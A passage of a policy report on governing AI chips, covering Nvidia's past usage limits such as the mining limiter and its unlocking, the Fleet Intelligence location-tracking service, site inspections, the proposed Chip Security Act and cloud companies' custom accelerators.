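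Contracts don't protect a vendor from every legal claim. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled thousands of flights and sued, and in 2025 a Georgia judge let it pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. The trespass claim is more relevant to chipmakers because it concerned code that Delta said it had not authorised. A vendor that added a location check or a usage limit to chips it had already sold, without the owners' clear consent, could face a similar claim.

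If an attacker hijacked a kill switch in Nvidia's chips, customers' lawyers would try to show that the company had foreseen the danger. Nvidia would find it hard to deny this, because its chief security officer has published a warning that such controls are "always a bad idea". This is a good legal reason for Nvidia not to build a kill switch voluntarily. If Congress required one, Nvidia could argue that it had no choice about including it, but it would still have to defend the quality of its engineering.

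## Usage limits Nvidia built for its own commercial reasons

Reber objected to controls operated by someone other than a chip's owner. Yet Nvidia has limited what customers can do with products they have bought, mostly to stop its cheap cards from competing with its expensive ones. Its methods have ranged from a contract clause to changes in the chip.

| Limit | What enforced it | Whom it served | How long it held |
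|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on gaming cards in data centres | Contract | Nvidia's data-centre business | Since late 2017 |
| Block on gaming cards in virtual machines | Driver | Nvidia's professional cards | Until March 2021, with workarounds |
| Virtual-GPU licence | Driver and licence server | Nvidia's software business | Since at least 2016 |
| Ethereum mining limiter | Driver, firmware and silicon | Gamers and Nvidia | First version under three weeks, second just under a year |
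| Slower chips for China | Silicon or firmware | Nvidia's sales in China | No well-known break |

### A contract clause against cheap cards

Nvidia sells gaming cards under the GeForce name and much more expensive cards to data centres. At the end of 2017 a top gaming card, the GTX 1080 Ti, cost $699, while the Tesla V100 cost more than $9,000, according to The Register's *Nvidia* (2018). The V100 was about 20 times as fast at double-precision arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need. But deep learning can use less precise arithmetic, so some data centres bought gaming cards instead. Nvidia had previously deterred businesses by deliberately slowing GeForce cards at certain tasks. bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* explains that this no longer worked, because slowing the new business workloads would have slowed consumers' work too.

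So Nvidia added a clause to the licence for the GeForce driver, the software through which a computer controls the card. Under the clause, the driver was "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing, which includes cryptocurrency mining. The licence doesn't cover the sale of the card, which Nvidia sells outright. But a GeForce card is far less useful without Nvidia's driver, so controlling the driver gives Nvidia a good deal of control over the card.

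Sakura Internet, a Japanese data-centre operator, was one of the first companies affected. It rented out servers with Titan X cards, which use the same driver, and Nvidia told it that downloading the driver onto those servers infringed Nvidia's copyright. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017) reproduces a machine translation of Sakura's notice to customers, which dates the clause to 30 November. On 21 December Sakura suspended new rentals of the Titan X servers but continued to offer those with Tesla cards. A reader commenting on the article estimated that the Titan X servers had been about four times as cost-effective as Sakura's best Tesla option.

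Nvidia justified the restriction by saying that gaming cards were not designed to run around the clock in crowded server racks. That may be true, but a warranty exclusion would have dealt with most of the problem. A technician at a medical research facility told The Register that researchers would have accepted losing the warranty, and called the threat of legal action "frankly disgusting". Nvidia replied that it didn't intend to stop non-commercial research below data-centre scale. It never precisely defined a data centre, and invited anyone who might be breaking the licence to contact its sales team.

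Nvidia's driver licence of February 2025 still contains the ban but drops the exception for mining. It also forbids users to bypass technical limits in the software and caps Nvidia's total liability at five dollars. A contract like this can restrain a company such as Sakura, which has a business and a reputation to protect, but it would do little to stop a smuggler's shell company.

### Limits in the driver

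A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Its owner can give it direct use of a physical graphics card, which is called GPU passthrough. Nvidia officially supported this in Windows virtual machines only on its professional Quadro cards. Users who tried it with a GeForce card got the error "code 43" and no working graphics.

Nvidia lifted the block at the end of March 2021, in driver 465.89. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Enables Beta Support For Virtualization On GeForce GPUs*, GeForce chips had always been capable of passthrough, and users had already found unofficial ways to enable it. The official beta did not work for everyone. Yen (2021) reported on a mailing list for passthrough users, in *NVIDIA has enabled GPU passthrough beta support for a Windows virtual machine*, that the virtual machine froze during installation and then kept crashing.

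Nvidia may have lost some sales because of the block. In a forum thread, *No more code error 43?*, a user who had been using an old AMD card said he would buy an Nvidia one if the new driver worked. He is only one enthusiast, but his case shows how a usage limit can send a customer to a competitor without one.

Nvidia's virtual-GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share a data-centre GPU, has a stricter limit. Customers need a licence for it, and if a virtual machine doesn't get one, its performance falls in stages:

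1. When the virtual machine starts, the GPU works at full capability.
2. After 20 minutes without a licence, the driver caps graphics at 15 frames per second and slows down programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running AI and other calculations on its GPUs.
3. After 24 hours, it caps graphics at three frames per second and CUDA stops working.

NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference* confirms that the restrictions end once the machine acquires a licence. For AI work, these restrictions are harsher than the RAND proposal in which an unlicensed GPU would keep 1% of its performance, because an AI program that depends on CUDA cannot run at all without a licence.

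Nvidia's *GRID Licensing Guide* (2016) shows that the company has had such a scheme for about ten years. The early version had no grace period. According to Nvidia's *GRID Licensing*, a virtual GPU on the Tesla M6 and M60 cards ran at reduced capability until it had a licence. Nvidia may have added the grace period to protect paying customers from faults in their licence servers. A governance licence would need a similar grace period.

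Nvidia's *Client Licensing User Guide* distinguishes licences that the software enforces from those that depend on the contract alone. Relying on a contract is reasonable for a company selling software to businesses it can invoice and sue, but a regulator trying to stop diversion would be dealing with people who had already decided to break the rules.

### The Ethereum mining limiter

Until 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by using GPUs to repeat a calculation called hashing as fast as possible. In early 2021, a GeForce RTX 3090 could bring in about $15 a day. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) describes professional miners buying cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, while gamers found empty shelves.

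Nvidia announced its response on 18 February 2021, a week before the $329 GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale. If the driver detected signs of Ethereum mining, it would cut the card's hash rate by about half. The hash rate is the number of hashes a card can calculate per second. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) presented the limit as a way to get cards to gamers. Notebookcheck put the RTX 3060 at 25 million hashes per second with the limiter and 45 to 50 million without it.

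Nvidia also announced a separate line of cards for miners, the CMP, with no display outputs. The best one calculated 86 million hashes per second on 320 watts, while the RTX 3080, a gaming card, managed 98 million on 224 watts. But Smith and Cutress point out that the separate line let Nvidia charge miners a different price without disturbing the gaming market. Miners also couldn't resell CMP cards to gamers after a crash in cryptocurrency prices. They had done this with ordinary cards after the previous boom, which hurt both Nvidia and AMD.

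Smith and Cutress doubted that the limiter would last. If it was only in the driver, miners could crack one version and use it on every RTX 3060. Bryan Del Rizzo, Nvidia's public relations director for GeForce, replied that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. Signature checks made the card reject drivers and firmware that Nvidia had not approved.

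Even if nobody could alter the driver, it still had to distinguish mining from other calculations. A commenter on Smith and Cutress's article compared this with Intel's restrictions on overclocking (running a processor above its rated speed). Hardware can easily measure its own speed, but detecting mining is much harder. Nvidia made detection easier by targeting one widely used algorithm.

Nvidia told customers that it was not limiting cards it had already sold (PC Gamer, *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*). This avoided a fight with existing owners, but Nvidia also had little choice, because those owners already had drivers without the limiter and could have kept using them.

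### Nvidia's own mistake

The first version of the limiter lasted less than three weeks before Nvidia itself broke it. In March 2021 the company released driver 470.05 to developers and people testing early versions of Windows. The driver lacked the complete limiter code, so an RTX 3060 could mine at full speed in at least some configurations. The German technology sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase tested the driver and reported the problem. Nvidia said it had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew the driver.

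Withdrawing the driver didn't help much, because copies were already circulating. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the card accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. It also had no expiry date, so Windows users could keep it indefinitely. Some protection remained, since the driver still checked the width of the card's connection to the computer, which is often narrow in mining machines. Most industrial miners also used Linux, and the faulty driver was for Windows. Still, Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limiter could earn about $5 a day in profit, enough to pay back its list price in a little over two months.

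Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that Nvidia restored the limiter with driver 466.27. In May, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which would start shipping late that month. These models had first gone on sale at full mining speed, so Nvidia's partners labelled the restricted cards "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, on boxes and in shop listings. Wuebbling says in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the change did not apply to cards people had already bought.

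### Third parties unlock it

Miners soon had a partial fix. In August 2021 NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced a way to reach 70% of full mining speed on the restricted cards. On 7 May 2022 it announced a complete unlock for all of them except the RTX 3050 and one version of the RTX 3080, which had a newer limiter. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that an independent team confirmed the unlock. On 19 May, NiceHash reached 90% of full speed on the two remaining cards, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

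The second version therefore held completely for about three months and partly for most of a year. It is unclear whether that was long enough to help gamers. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) says that graphics card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, before the full unlock. But mining profits and card supplies were changing too, so the fall in prices doesn't show how much the limiter achieved. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining, which removed most of the reason for the limiter.

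Customers disagreed about the limiter. Sophos, a security company, quotes readers from the time, including one who praised Nvidia and one who asked why the limiter didn't violate antitrust law. Others objected because they used the same card for both games and mining.

### The 2022 data theft

On 23 February 2022 Nvidia discovered that intruders had broken into its systems. They had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information, the company said in a statement to IT Pro (*Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*). A group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen at least a terabyte of data. It threatened to publish a folder of hardware information unless Nvidia released a firmware update removing the mining limiter from all 30-series cards. The group also wanted Nvidia to make its GPU drivers open source.

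PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials* reports that Nvidia refused to remove the limiter. Lapsus$ published source code for some of Nvidia's graphics software, then employee credentials. The FPS Review's *Over 70,000 NVIDIA Employee Email Addresses and Password Hashes Leaked* reports 71,335 exposed accounts.

If Lapsus$ could force Nvidia to disable the limiter with an official update, it would not have to defeat the limiter on individual cards. A location check or expiring licence would give attackers a similar reason to coerce the chipmaker, and a foreign intelligence service could try to obtain Nvidia's signing key quietly, without public threats. This supports Reber's warning about attackers. But the group's demand that Nvidia remove the limiter doesn't prove that the limiter caused the theft. Nvidia's chip designs were valuable and the group also demanded open-source drivers,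 so it might have robbed the company anyway.

### Reduced chips for China

Nvidia also limited its own products to meet US export rules. The October 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both calculation speed and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 could exchange data at the threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. For China, the company introduced the A800, which appeared to be the same chip with that speed cut to 400, according to a distributor's specification that eeNews Europe cites.

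A fast link matters when thousands of chips train one model, because they constantly exchange results, but it matters much less for work that fits on a single chip. Caixin's *Will Nvidia's Custom-Made New Chip for China Work?* (2022) reports that analysts expected the A800 to be good enough for most uses. Nvidia had complied by slowing the link, which took away relatively little of what customers wanted.

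Nvidia told Data Center Knowledge that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US limit (*Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip*). Nvidia did not explain in that statement whether it had disabled part of the silicon or restricted it in firmware, which would be easier to undo. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guessed that the chip had a lock like the one on mining cards. There is no well-known case of anyone restoring an A800 to full speed, but that is weak evidence that the limit was secure, because a Chinese laboratory that succeeded would have every reason to keep quiet, unlike a miner, who could profit by publishing an unlock.

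The US government ended this arrangement after a year, in October 2023, by banning sales to China of both the A800 and the H800, the equivalent chip from the Hopper generation. The new rules focused on a chip's processing power, so slowing its links was no longer enough. Nvidia then developed the H20 and two weaker products, the L20 and L2, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*.

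The reduced chips show that Nvidia will redesign a product to satisfy a government when it would otherwise lose the sale, but that it will do only what the rule literally requires. If Congress required a way to detect diversion without specifying how secure it had to be, Nvidia would probably choose the method that was cheapest and least unpopular with customers.

### Intel's paid features

Intel has used similar limits to make money more directly. Around 2010 it sold codes that unlocked extra performance in a cheap desktop processor, but dropped the idea after complaints that buyers were paying twice for hardware they already owned. It revived the idea for businesses with Intel On Demand, introduced with its 2023 generation of Xeon server processors. Some of these chips contain circuits for jobs such as compression and encryption that stay off until the customer buys the right to use them.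 The customer then loads a signed licence made for that particular processor, which checks it before turning the feature on.

Intel's lock is harder to bypass than the mining limiter for two reasons. The processor doesn't have to infer what a program is doing, because the feature is either on or off, and the processor checks the licence itself, so an old driver won't bypass the lock. But Intel's licence can be a one-off purchase, whereas a governance licence would have to expire regularly to give a regulator continuing control. An Intel customer who doesn't pay also keeps an ordinary working processor.

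### What these limits say about governance features

Nvidia would find it hard to argue that usage limits on its chips are technically impossible or that customers would never tolerate them. Its virtual-GPU licence already withdraws computing functions from machines that fail to renew their permission, and businesses have bought it for years. But those businesses know about the limit when they buy, and they can remove it by paying. A foreign customer could not pay to remove a location check or a government licence requirement, so it could react much more negatively.

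It is unclear how well a limit would hold against a state. NiceHash, an ordinary software company, defeated the mining limiter, and the reward for unlocking an AI accelerator would be much greater. Smith estimated the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 in March 2021 at about $5 a day. An accelerator would rent for $72 a day at the illustrative price of $3 an hour, and a government might value it far more for military or scientific work. A government would also have better laboratories than NiceHash and no reason to fear a lawsuit from Nvidia.

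Some of the limiter's problems would not affect a location check, which doesn't need to recognise what the chip is calculating. They would matter more for a rule that required a licence only for large AI training runs. Developers could try to disguise such a run or split it into smaller jobs, much as miners tried to avoid detection.

A faulty driver like Nvidia's could also undermine location checks, since one signed release without the check can affect every chip that accepts it. Nvidia could give its software an expiry date. Petrie and colleagues propose blocking any chip that hasn't had an update in three months, which would have limited the damage from a mistake like the one in 2021. It would also leave customers dependent on Nvidia to keep issuing updates, and that kind of dependence makes foreign buyers nervous.

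Of these limits, the mining limiter came closest to discouraging willing buyers, but Nvidia gave up little by adding it. Cards were so scarce that gamers would probably buy whatever miners didn't, and miners could buy a CMP card instead. The data-centre clause and virtual-GPU licence steered customers towards more expensive products, and the A800 preserved sales that Nvidia would otherwise have lost. None of these cases shows that Nvidia would voluntarily limit its chips if that meant losing customers it could not replace.

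## Location tracking and inspections that vendors designed themselves

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software meant to help data centres keep their GPUs running. It can also help export inspectors locate those GPUs. Nvidia designed and runs the software, and decides who has to use it. It was optional at first, but less than a year later Nvidia required all cloud companies of one type outside the United States to use it.

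### How Fleet Intelligence works

In the post that announced the general release, Nvidia describes roughly the following process:

1. The data-centre operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so the operator can check what it does.
2. The agent reads each GPU's temperature, power use, errors and workload, the state of the links between GPUs, and the driver and firmware versions. It cannot change any settings.
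3. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's two newest generations, the agent also puts each GPU through remote attestation, daily or on demand, and Nvidia's attestation service returns a pass or a fail.
4. The agent sends its data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The operator can view its GPUs there on a dashboard, grouped by site, and download reports that include the attestation results.

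Nvidia charges nothing for the service. Most of it is ordinary maintenance, which gives operators a reason unrelated to export controls to install the agent. A program that only reported location would bring them problems and little benefit.

The service also monitors Hopper chips such as the H100, but without attestation, even though the H100 has a suitable key. For those chips, Nvidia has to rely on reports from the agent, which runs on a server the operator controls. A dishonest operator could probably alter a copy of the public code to report GPUs that were somewhere else.

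### Where the location comes from

An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with servers that Nvidia runs, according to TRT World. A fast reply would show that the chip was near one of those servers.

It is less clear that the released version works this way. Nvidia's release post does not mention delay measurement. It describes "compute zones", groups of servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, which suggests operators supply at least some of the location data. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not specified how it will verify locations for audits.

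The method of locating a chip matters because attestation can't detect that the chip has moved. Suppose an operator ships Blackwell servers from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai, keeps the agent running and routes its traffic through a computer in Malaysia. The GPUs are genuine and their firmware is unaltered, so they pass attestation, and the traffic appears to come from Malaysia. A delay measurement would expose the move, because a signed reply from Shanghai would reach a server in Kuala Lumpur at least 37 milliseconds after the server sent its request.

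Delay measurements are also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A signal travels 20 miles and back in a third of a millisecond, so a small delay in a router could throw off the result. That accuracy would still easily distinguish Malaysia from China, but it might not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, just across a narrow strait, which would matter if an export licence covered only one of them.

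### Who sees the data

The operator sees the location of its own GPUs, but accounts differ on whether Nvidia sees it too. Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia could see if its chips appeared in places where they were not permitted. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes a TechCrunch report that the software "does not provide data directly to Nvidia". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

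These accounts are compatible if Nvidia stores the data but does not normally let its staff look at an identified customer's records. According to the release post, the service gathers anonymous fault data from all its users to help predict failures, so some information does reach Nvidia's engineers.

BIS sees location data when it audits a customer. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, those audits use the tool's records. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive data at other times.

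This arrangement could cause Nvidia legal trouble. BIS is harsher on a company that ignores information it has than on one that never collected it. The agency could argue that location records on Nvidia's servers count as information Nvidia has, even if its compliance staff never open them. Nvidia could reply that the records belong to its customers, like files a business stores with a cloud provider. Nvidia would be safer settling the question in its contracts before a customer's chips are found in China.

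### What it cannot do

Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a GPU. If it shows a chip in Shanghai, the chip keeps working, and someone has to decide whether to investigate, stop supplying the customer or tell BIS.

It also provides no data on a chip whose owner never installs the agent. A smuggler who resells a server has no reason to install it, and the new owner would want to avoid it. If an enrolled GPU disappears, the operator's dashboard might show that it is missing, but an operator involved in the smuggling would not report it.

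On 30 November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said that servers with Blackwell chips reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. If that customer had enrolled the servers, the records might have shown roughly when they went missing, but would not have shown where they went.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A company in China can rent a GPU in Malaysia without moving it, which the Commerce Department's remote-access rule addresses. Nvidia limited Chinese customers to 49% of each cloud provider's computing services, according to Tom's Hardware. It has also asked neoclouds for assurances that restricted companies won't use its chips remotely, according to a CNBC report relayed in World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. Fleet Intelligence can't check whether cloud providers follow the limit or keep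 those assurances.

### From opt-in to compulsory

Nvidia demonstrated the location feature privately for some months before the press reported it in December 2025. When it announced the software that month, Nvidia called it an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and repeated that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The announcement was about uptime and energy use. Neither it nor the post for the general release, which TecnoAndroid dates to 11 May 2026, mentioned smuggling or export controls.

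By November, cloud companies in South-East Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, which makes the status valuable when chips are scarce. Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would also have to enrol.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for neoclouds outside the United States. This time it described the software as technology to combat smuggling and diversion. Huang was due to appear before House committees behind closed doors the next day and before the Senate Banking Committee two days after that. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg, which described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

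Nvidia made this change within seven months of the general release and has not attributed it to any technical advance. By then, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department had just tightened its rules, and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed were under scrutiny. Political pressure therefore probably explains the timing better than engineering does.

The requirement also weakens a distinction that Nvidia drew in 2025. Reber, its chief security officer, defended phone-finding software because it was optional and the user controlled it. A neocloud that must run Fleet Intelligence can still read the agent's code, but it can no longer refuse to run it. Nvidia made the software compulsory for these companies before Congress did, which gives an example to foreign buyers who feared that an optional feature would become compulsory.

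Shares in two neoclouds that the rule might affect, IREN of Australia and Nebius of the Netherlands, rose about 9% after the announcement, according to Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*. Share prices move for many reasons, and IREN had less to lose than most because it had already tested the software before its general release. But a rise that large suggests that investors did not widely expect tracking to drive away these companies' customers.

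Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not say which chips it covers. It also disclosed no penalty for companies that don't comply, as TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes. Nvidia didn't define "non-US neocloud" either, so it is unclear whether the term includes an American company with a data centre in Malaysia.

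### How many chips it covers

Nobody outside Nvidia has checked its figure of more than 100,000 covered GPUs, and the company did not publish a total to compare it with.

Nvidia's revenue allows a rough estimate of the share of its accelerators that Fleet Intelligence covers. The company took in about $500 billion in the 21 months to October 2026, around 90% of it from data centres. At $100,000 per accelerator, including networking and other equipment, that data-centre revenue would come from 4.5 million accelerators, and Fleet Intelligence would cover a little over 2% of them. The true share is probably lower, because $100,000 is a high estimate and many chips from earlier years are still running.

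The new requirement should raise the number, but it probably won't cover most of Nvidia's chips, because it does not apply to the American hyperscalers that buy so many of them. Excluding them is easy to defend if the aim is to catch smugglers, because hyperscalers such as Microsoft are unlikely to sell their GPUs through shell companies.

Leaving out foreign buyers that aren't cloud companies is harder to defend. An investigation by C4ADS, a non-profit research group, found that restricted processors had reached China through routes including research initiatives and shell companies, according to Tom's Hardware. Under the requirement as announced, a smuggler could avoid Fleet Intelligence by claiming to want the servers for its own research. Nvidia could close this gap by requiring every customer in high-risk countries to use the software.

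### Inspections after delivery

Nvidia also sends people to customers' sites to check that its products are still where they are permitted to be. On 30 November it promised to continue these visits, but did not say how many it makes, how it chooses sites or whether it warns customers first.

Huang has publicly relied on these checks, saying that Nvidia had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion" (CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*). How strong this evidence is depends on how many sites Nvidia sampled. If 2% of sites had diverted chips and Nvidia picked 20 sites at random, it would have a 67% chance of missing all of them. It would need to visit about 149 sites to have a 95% chance of picking at least one, and its inspectors would still have to notice the diversion.

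Nvidia's own tracking and inspections might not detect diversion. Dan Traficonte, an expert on US-China technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that a sophisticated enough customer could divert chips despite Nvidia's tracking. Inspectors also have to spot decoys like the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, and customers can deny them access. In November, Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs, but he later told senators that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections. A private company has no search warrant, so if a customer refuses an inspection, Nvidia can only stop doing business with it.

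Inspections would work better if combined with Fleet Intelligence. To catch dummies, an inspector could ask the operator to switch on the servers and have each GPU sign a fresh number, then compare the answers with Nvidia's sales records. For this to work on Hopper chips, Nvidia would need to extend Fleet Intelligence's attestation to that generation.

AMD and Intel do not appear to have announced a comparable location service or inspection programme for their accelerators, though they have some of the components. AMD publishes open-source software for monitoring its data-centre GPUs, and Intel has sold a remote attestation service called Trust Authority, but neither tool establishes where a chip is. BIS's guidance to the whole industry recommends site visits or audits, so the two companies may check customers without publicising it. They have fewer accelerators to track than Nvidia does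 and face much less pressure from Congress.

### The rest of Nvidia's 2026 programme

The software and inspections are part of a larger compliance programme Nvidia put together in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia removed half of the Asian companies from its list of pre-approved buyers. Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export compliance and trade risk.

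On 30 November Nvidia added a chief compliance officer and a vice-president for global intelligence, whose team will assess the security risks of products and customers. Both will report to Huang, as will the chief security officer. The compliance chief will also report to the board. A week earlier, Nvidia had said that the compliance chief would report to a board committee. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, called the role "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive", according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

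The compliance chief's reporting line matters for location tracking because someone has to act on the results. A compliance chief who wants to cut off a large customer may have to overrule the sales staff, and Huang is responsible for both sales and compliance. Reporting directly to the board would help if directors were willing to side with the compliance chief against Huang.

### What Nvidia gains by designing the feature

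Nvidia controls the specification because it built the feature itself. It chose a read-only agent with no shutdown function and left attestation off its older chips. It doesn't have to meet an outside standard of accuracy or let independent testers try to fool the system. A regulator writing the specification might have asked for delay measurements on every exported chip and a firmware lock for those that didn't respond.

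Nvidia also controls the service that holds the data. This may benefit its business directly, because information about faults in many customers' GPUs can help it predict failures and design better products. If the government built a separate tracking system, Nvidia would bear some of the cost and might get none of this information.

Because Nvidia controlled the timing, it could announce the requirement the day before Huang's House interview without committing to a start date. The June version of the Chip Security Act would instead give Commerce a year to issue a final rule, and chipmakers would have to follow its schedule.

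A company with a working voluntary system can also argue that a mandate is unnecessary, or that the government should at least accept the existing tool. Nvidia did not argue on 30 November that a mandate was unnecessary. It said it had confidence in Congress to set export limits and supported legislation to authorise the remote-access rules, but its passage on Fleet Intelligence took no position on the Chip Security Act.

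Nvidia's record suggests that it prefers to support a principle while keeping control over how to carry it out. In the same statement, it said it had "always supported" giving American and allied customers first access to leading chips. Yet in 2025 it led the effort to defeat the GAIN AI Act, which would have put priority for American buyers into law. It could take the same approach to location verification.

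However, Nvidia's own requirement undercuts the claim that tracking is infeasible, and Huang has weakened the case for leaving it to companies. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for a partnership between industry and government. That statement spreads the blame for past smuggling, but it also gives the government a reason to set rules.

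Nvidia might even come to want a mandate if Fleet Intelligence satisfied it. Nvidia has already paid to develop its system, whereas AMD would have to build one or arrange audits. A mandate would also stop buyers from avoiding tracking by switching to AMD.

### Compared with a legal mandate

The table compares Nvidia's requirement with the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, the latest with a published text.

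| | Nvidia's requirement | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nvidia GPUs at neoclouds outside the United States | Data-centre accelerators from any American designer, when someone exports them or transfers them abroad |
| Independence | Nvidia sets the rules and runs the service, and BIS can audit customers | Commerce sets the rules, but may accept companies' own attestations |
| Tamper resistance | Signed identity on the two newest generations, with an undisclosed method for location | Depends on the method Commerce chooses |
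| Refusal | No announced penalty, though Nvidia could stop selling | Presumably the ordinary penalties for breaking export rules |

The act has wider coverage, but Nvidia could reach some chips that the act would miss. The act would apparently not apply to an H100 that a Malaysian neocloud bought in 2024 and still uses. Nvidia could require the neocloud to enrol that chip before buying more. It could also start without waiting for Commerce to write a rule.

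The main weakness of Nvidia's system is that it isn't independent. Nvidia could lose a customer and face questions about earlier sales if it checked strictly, so it has a reason to accept a doubtful explanation for missing chips. According to Hendrix's transcript of the Senate hearing, Scott, the committee's chairman, asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight". A mandate would not provide that oversight if Commerce accepted Fleet Intelligence reports without testing them, because Commerce would still be relying on a company with a conflict of interest.

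A mandate could improve tamper resistance by requiring outside tests, fresh signed replies and delay measurements from servers Nvidia did not run. But the act does not require location checks that need physical hardware changes, so a regulator would still depend on the keys and firmware protections the vendors have already built. A state with a good laboratory might defeat either system.

The act and Nvidia's own requirement differ most in what happens when a customer refuses. Under the act, exporting a chip without an approved mechanism would be illegal, however valuable the customer. Under its own requirement, Nvidia decides whether to turn the customer away. Doing so costs it little while chips are scarce. If supply caught up with demand, each refusal would mean a lost sale, and Nvidia could relax the requirement without anyone's permission.

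## Cloud companies that design their own accelerators

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design accelerators mainly for their own data centres. They therefore have little reason to worry about smuggling and few hardware buyers whom governance features might put off, but they also earn nothing by making their chips easier for outsiders to check. This has started to change for Google, which delivered TPUs to other companies' data centres for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. Amazon intends to start selling its own chips in late 2027.

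### Four companies' chips

Google is far ahead of the other three, with about a quarter of the computing power that the main designers shipped in spring 2026. It uses some of its TPUs to train and run its Gemini models and rents others out. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Vahdat (2026) counts nearly 100 outside customers, including AI labs, trading firms and universities.

Amazon's Trainium had under 5% of the same total. Amazon itself, Anthropic and OpenAI use most of the chips, according to iDNES.cz's *Amazon dodá své čipy do firemních datových center. Míří na zákazníky Nvidie*. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business AWS, says in Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* that AWS installs an AI chip every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year. AWS also plans to add two million Nvidia GPUs over two years. If both rates are steady, roughly 1.25 million of the chips it installs each year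 come from elsewhere, presumably mostly from Amazon itself. Amazon's revenue figures are less helpful because they cover more than AI chips. *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) gives the annual rate for all its custom chips, which include general-purpose processors and networking hardware, according to finanzen.at's *Amazon Founder Jeff Bezos Just Delivered Great News for Anthropic* (2026).

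Nellis and Cherney report in *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* that Microsoft may install more than a million of its new Maia 300 chips in 2027 to run its own AI services. Reuters had earlier reported that Microsoft was seeking manufacturing capacity for just over 300,000 that year, as cited in Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip*. Microsoft said that figure was misleading. A rack of 96 chips uses about 167 kilowatts, so a million chips would need around 1.7 gigawatts, close to the "multi-gigawatt" deployments Microsoft has promised.

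Meta has used its chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), mostly to rank posts and adverts in its own apps. Epoch AI's shipment estimates don't cover MTIA or Microsoft's Maia, so the two chips' share of the world's computing power is unclear.

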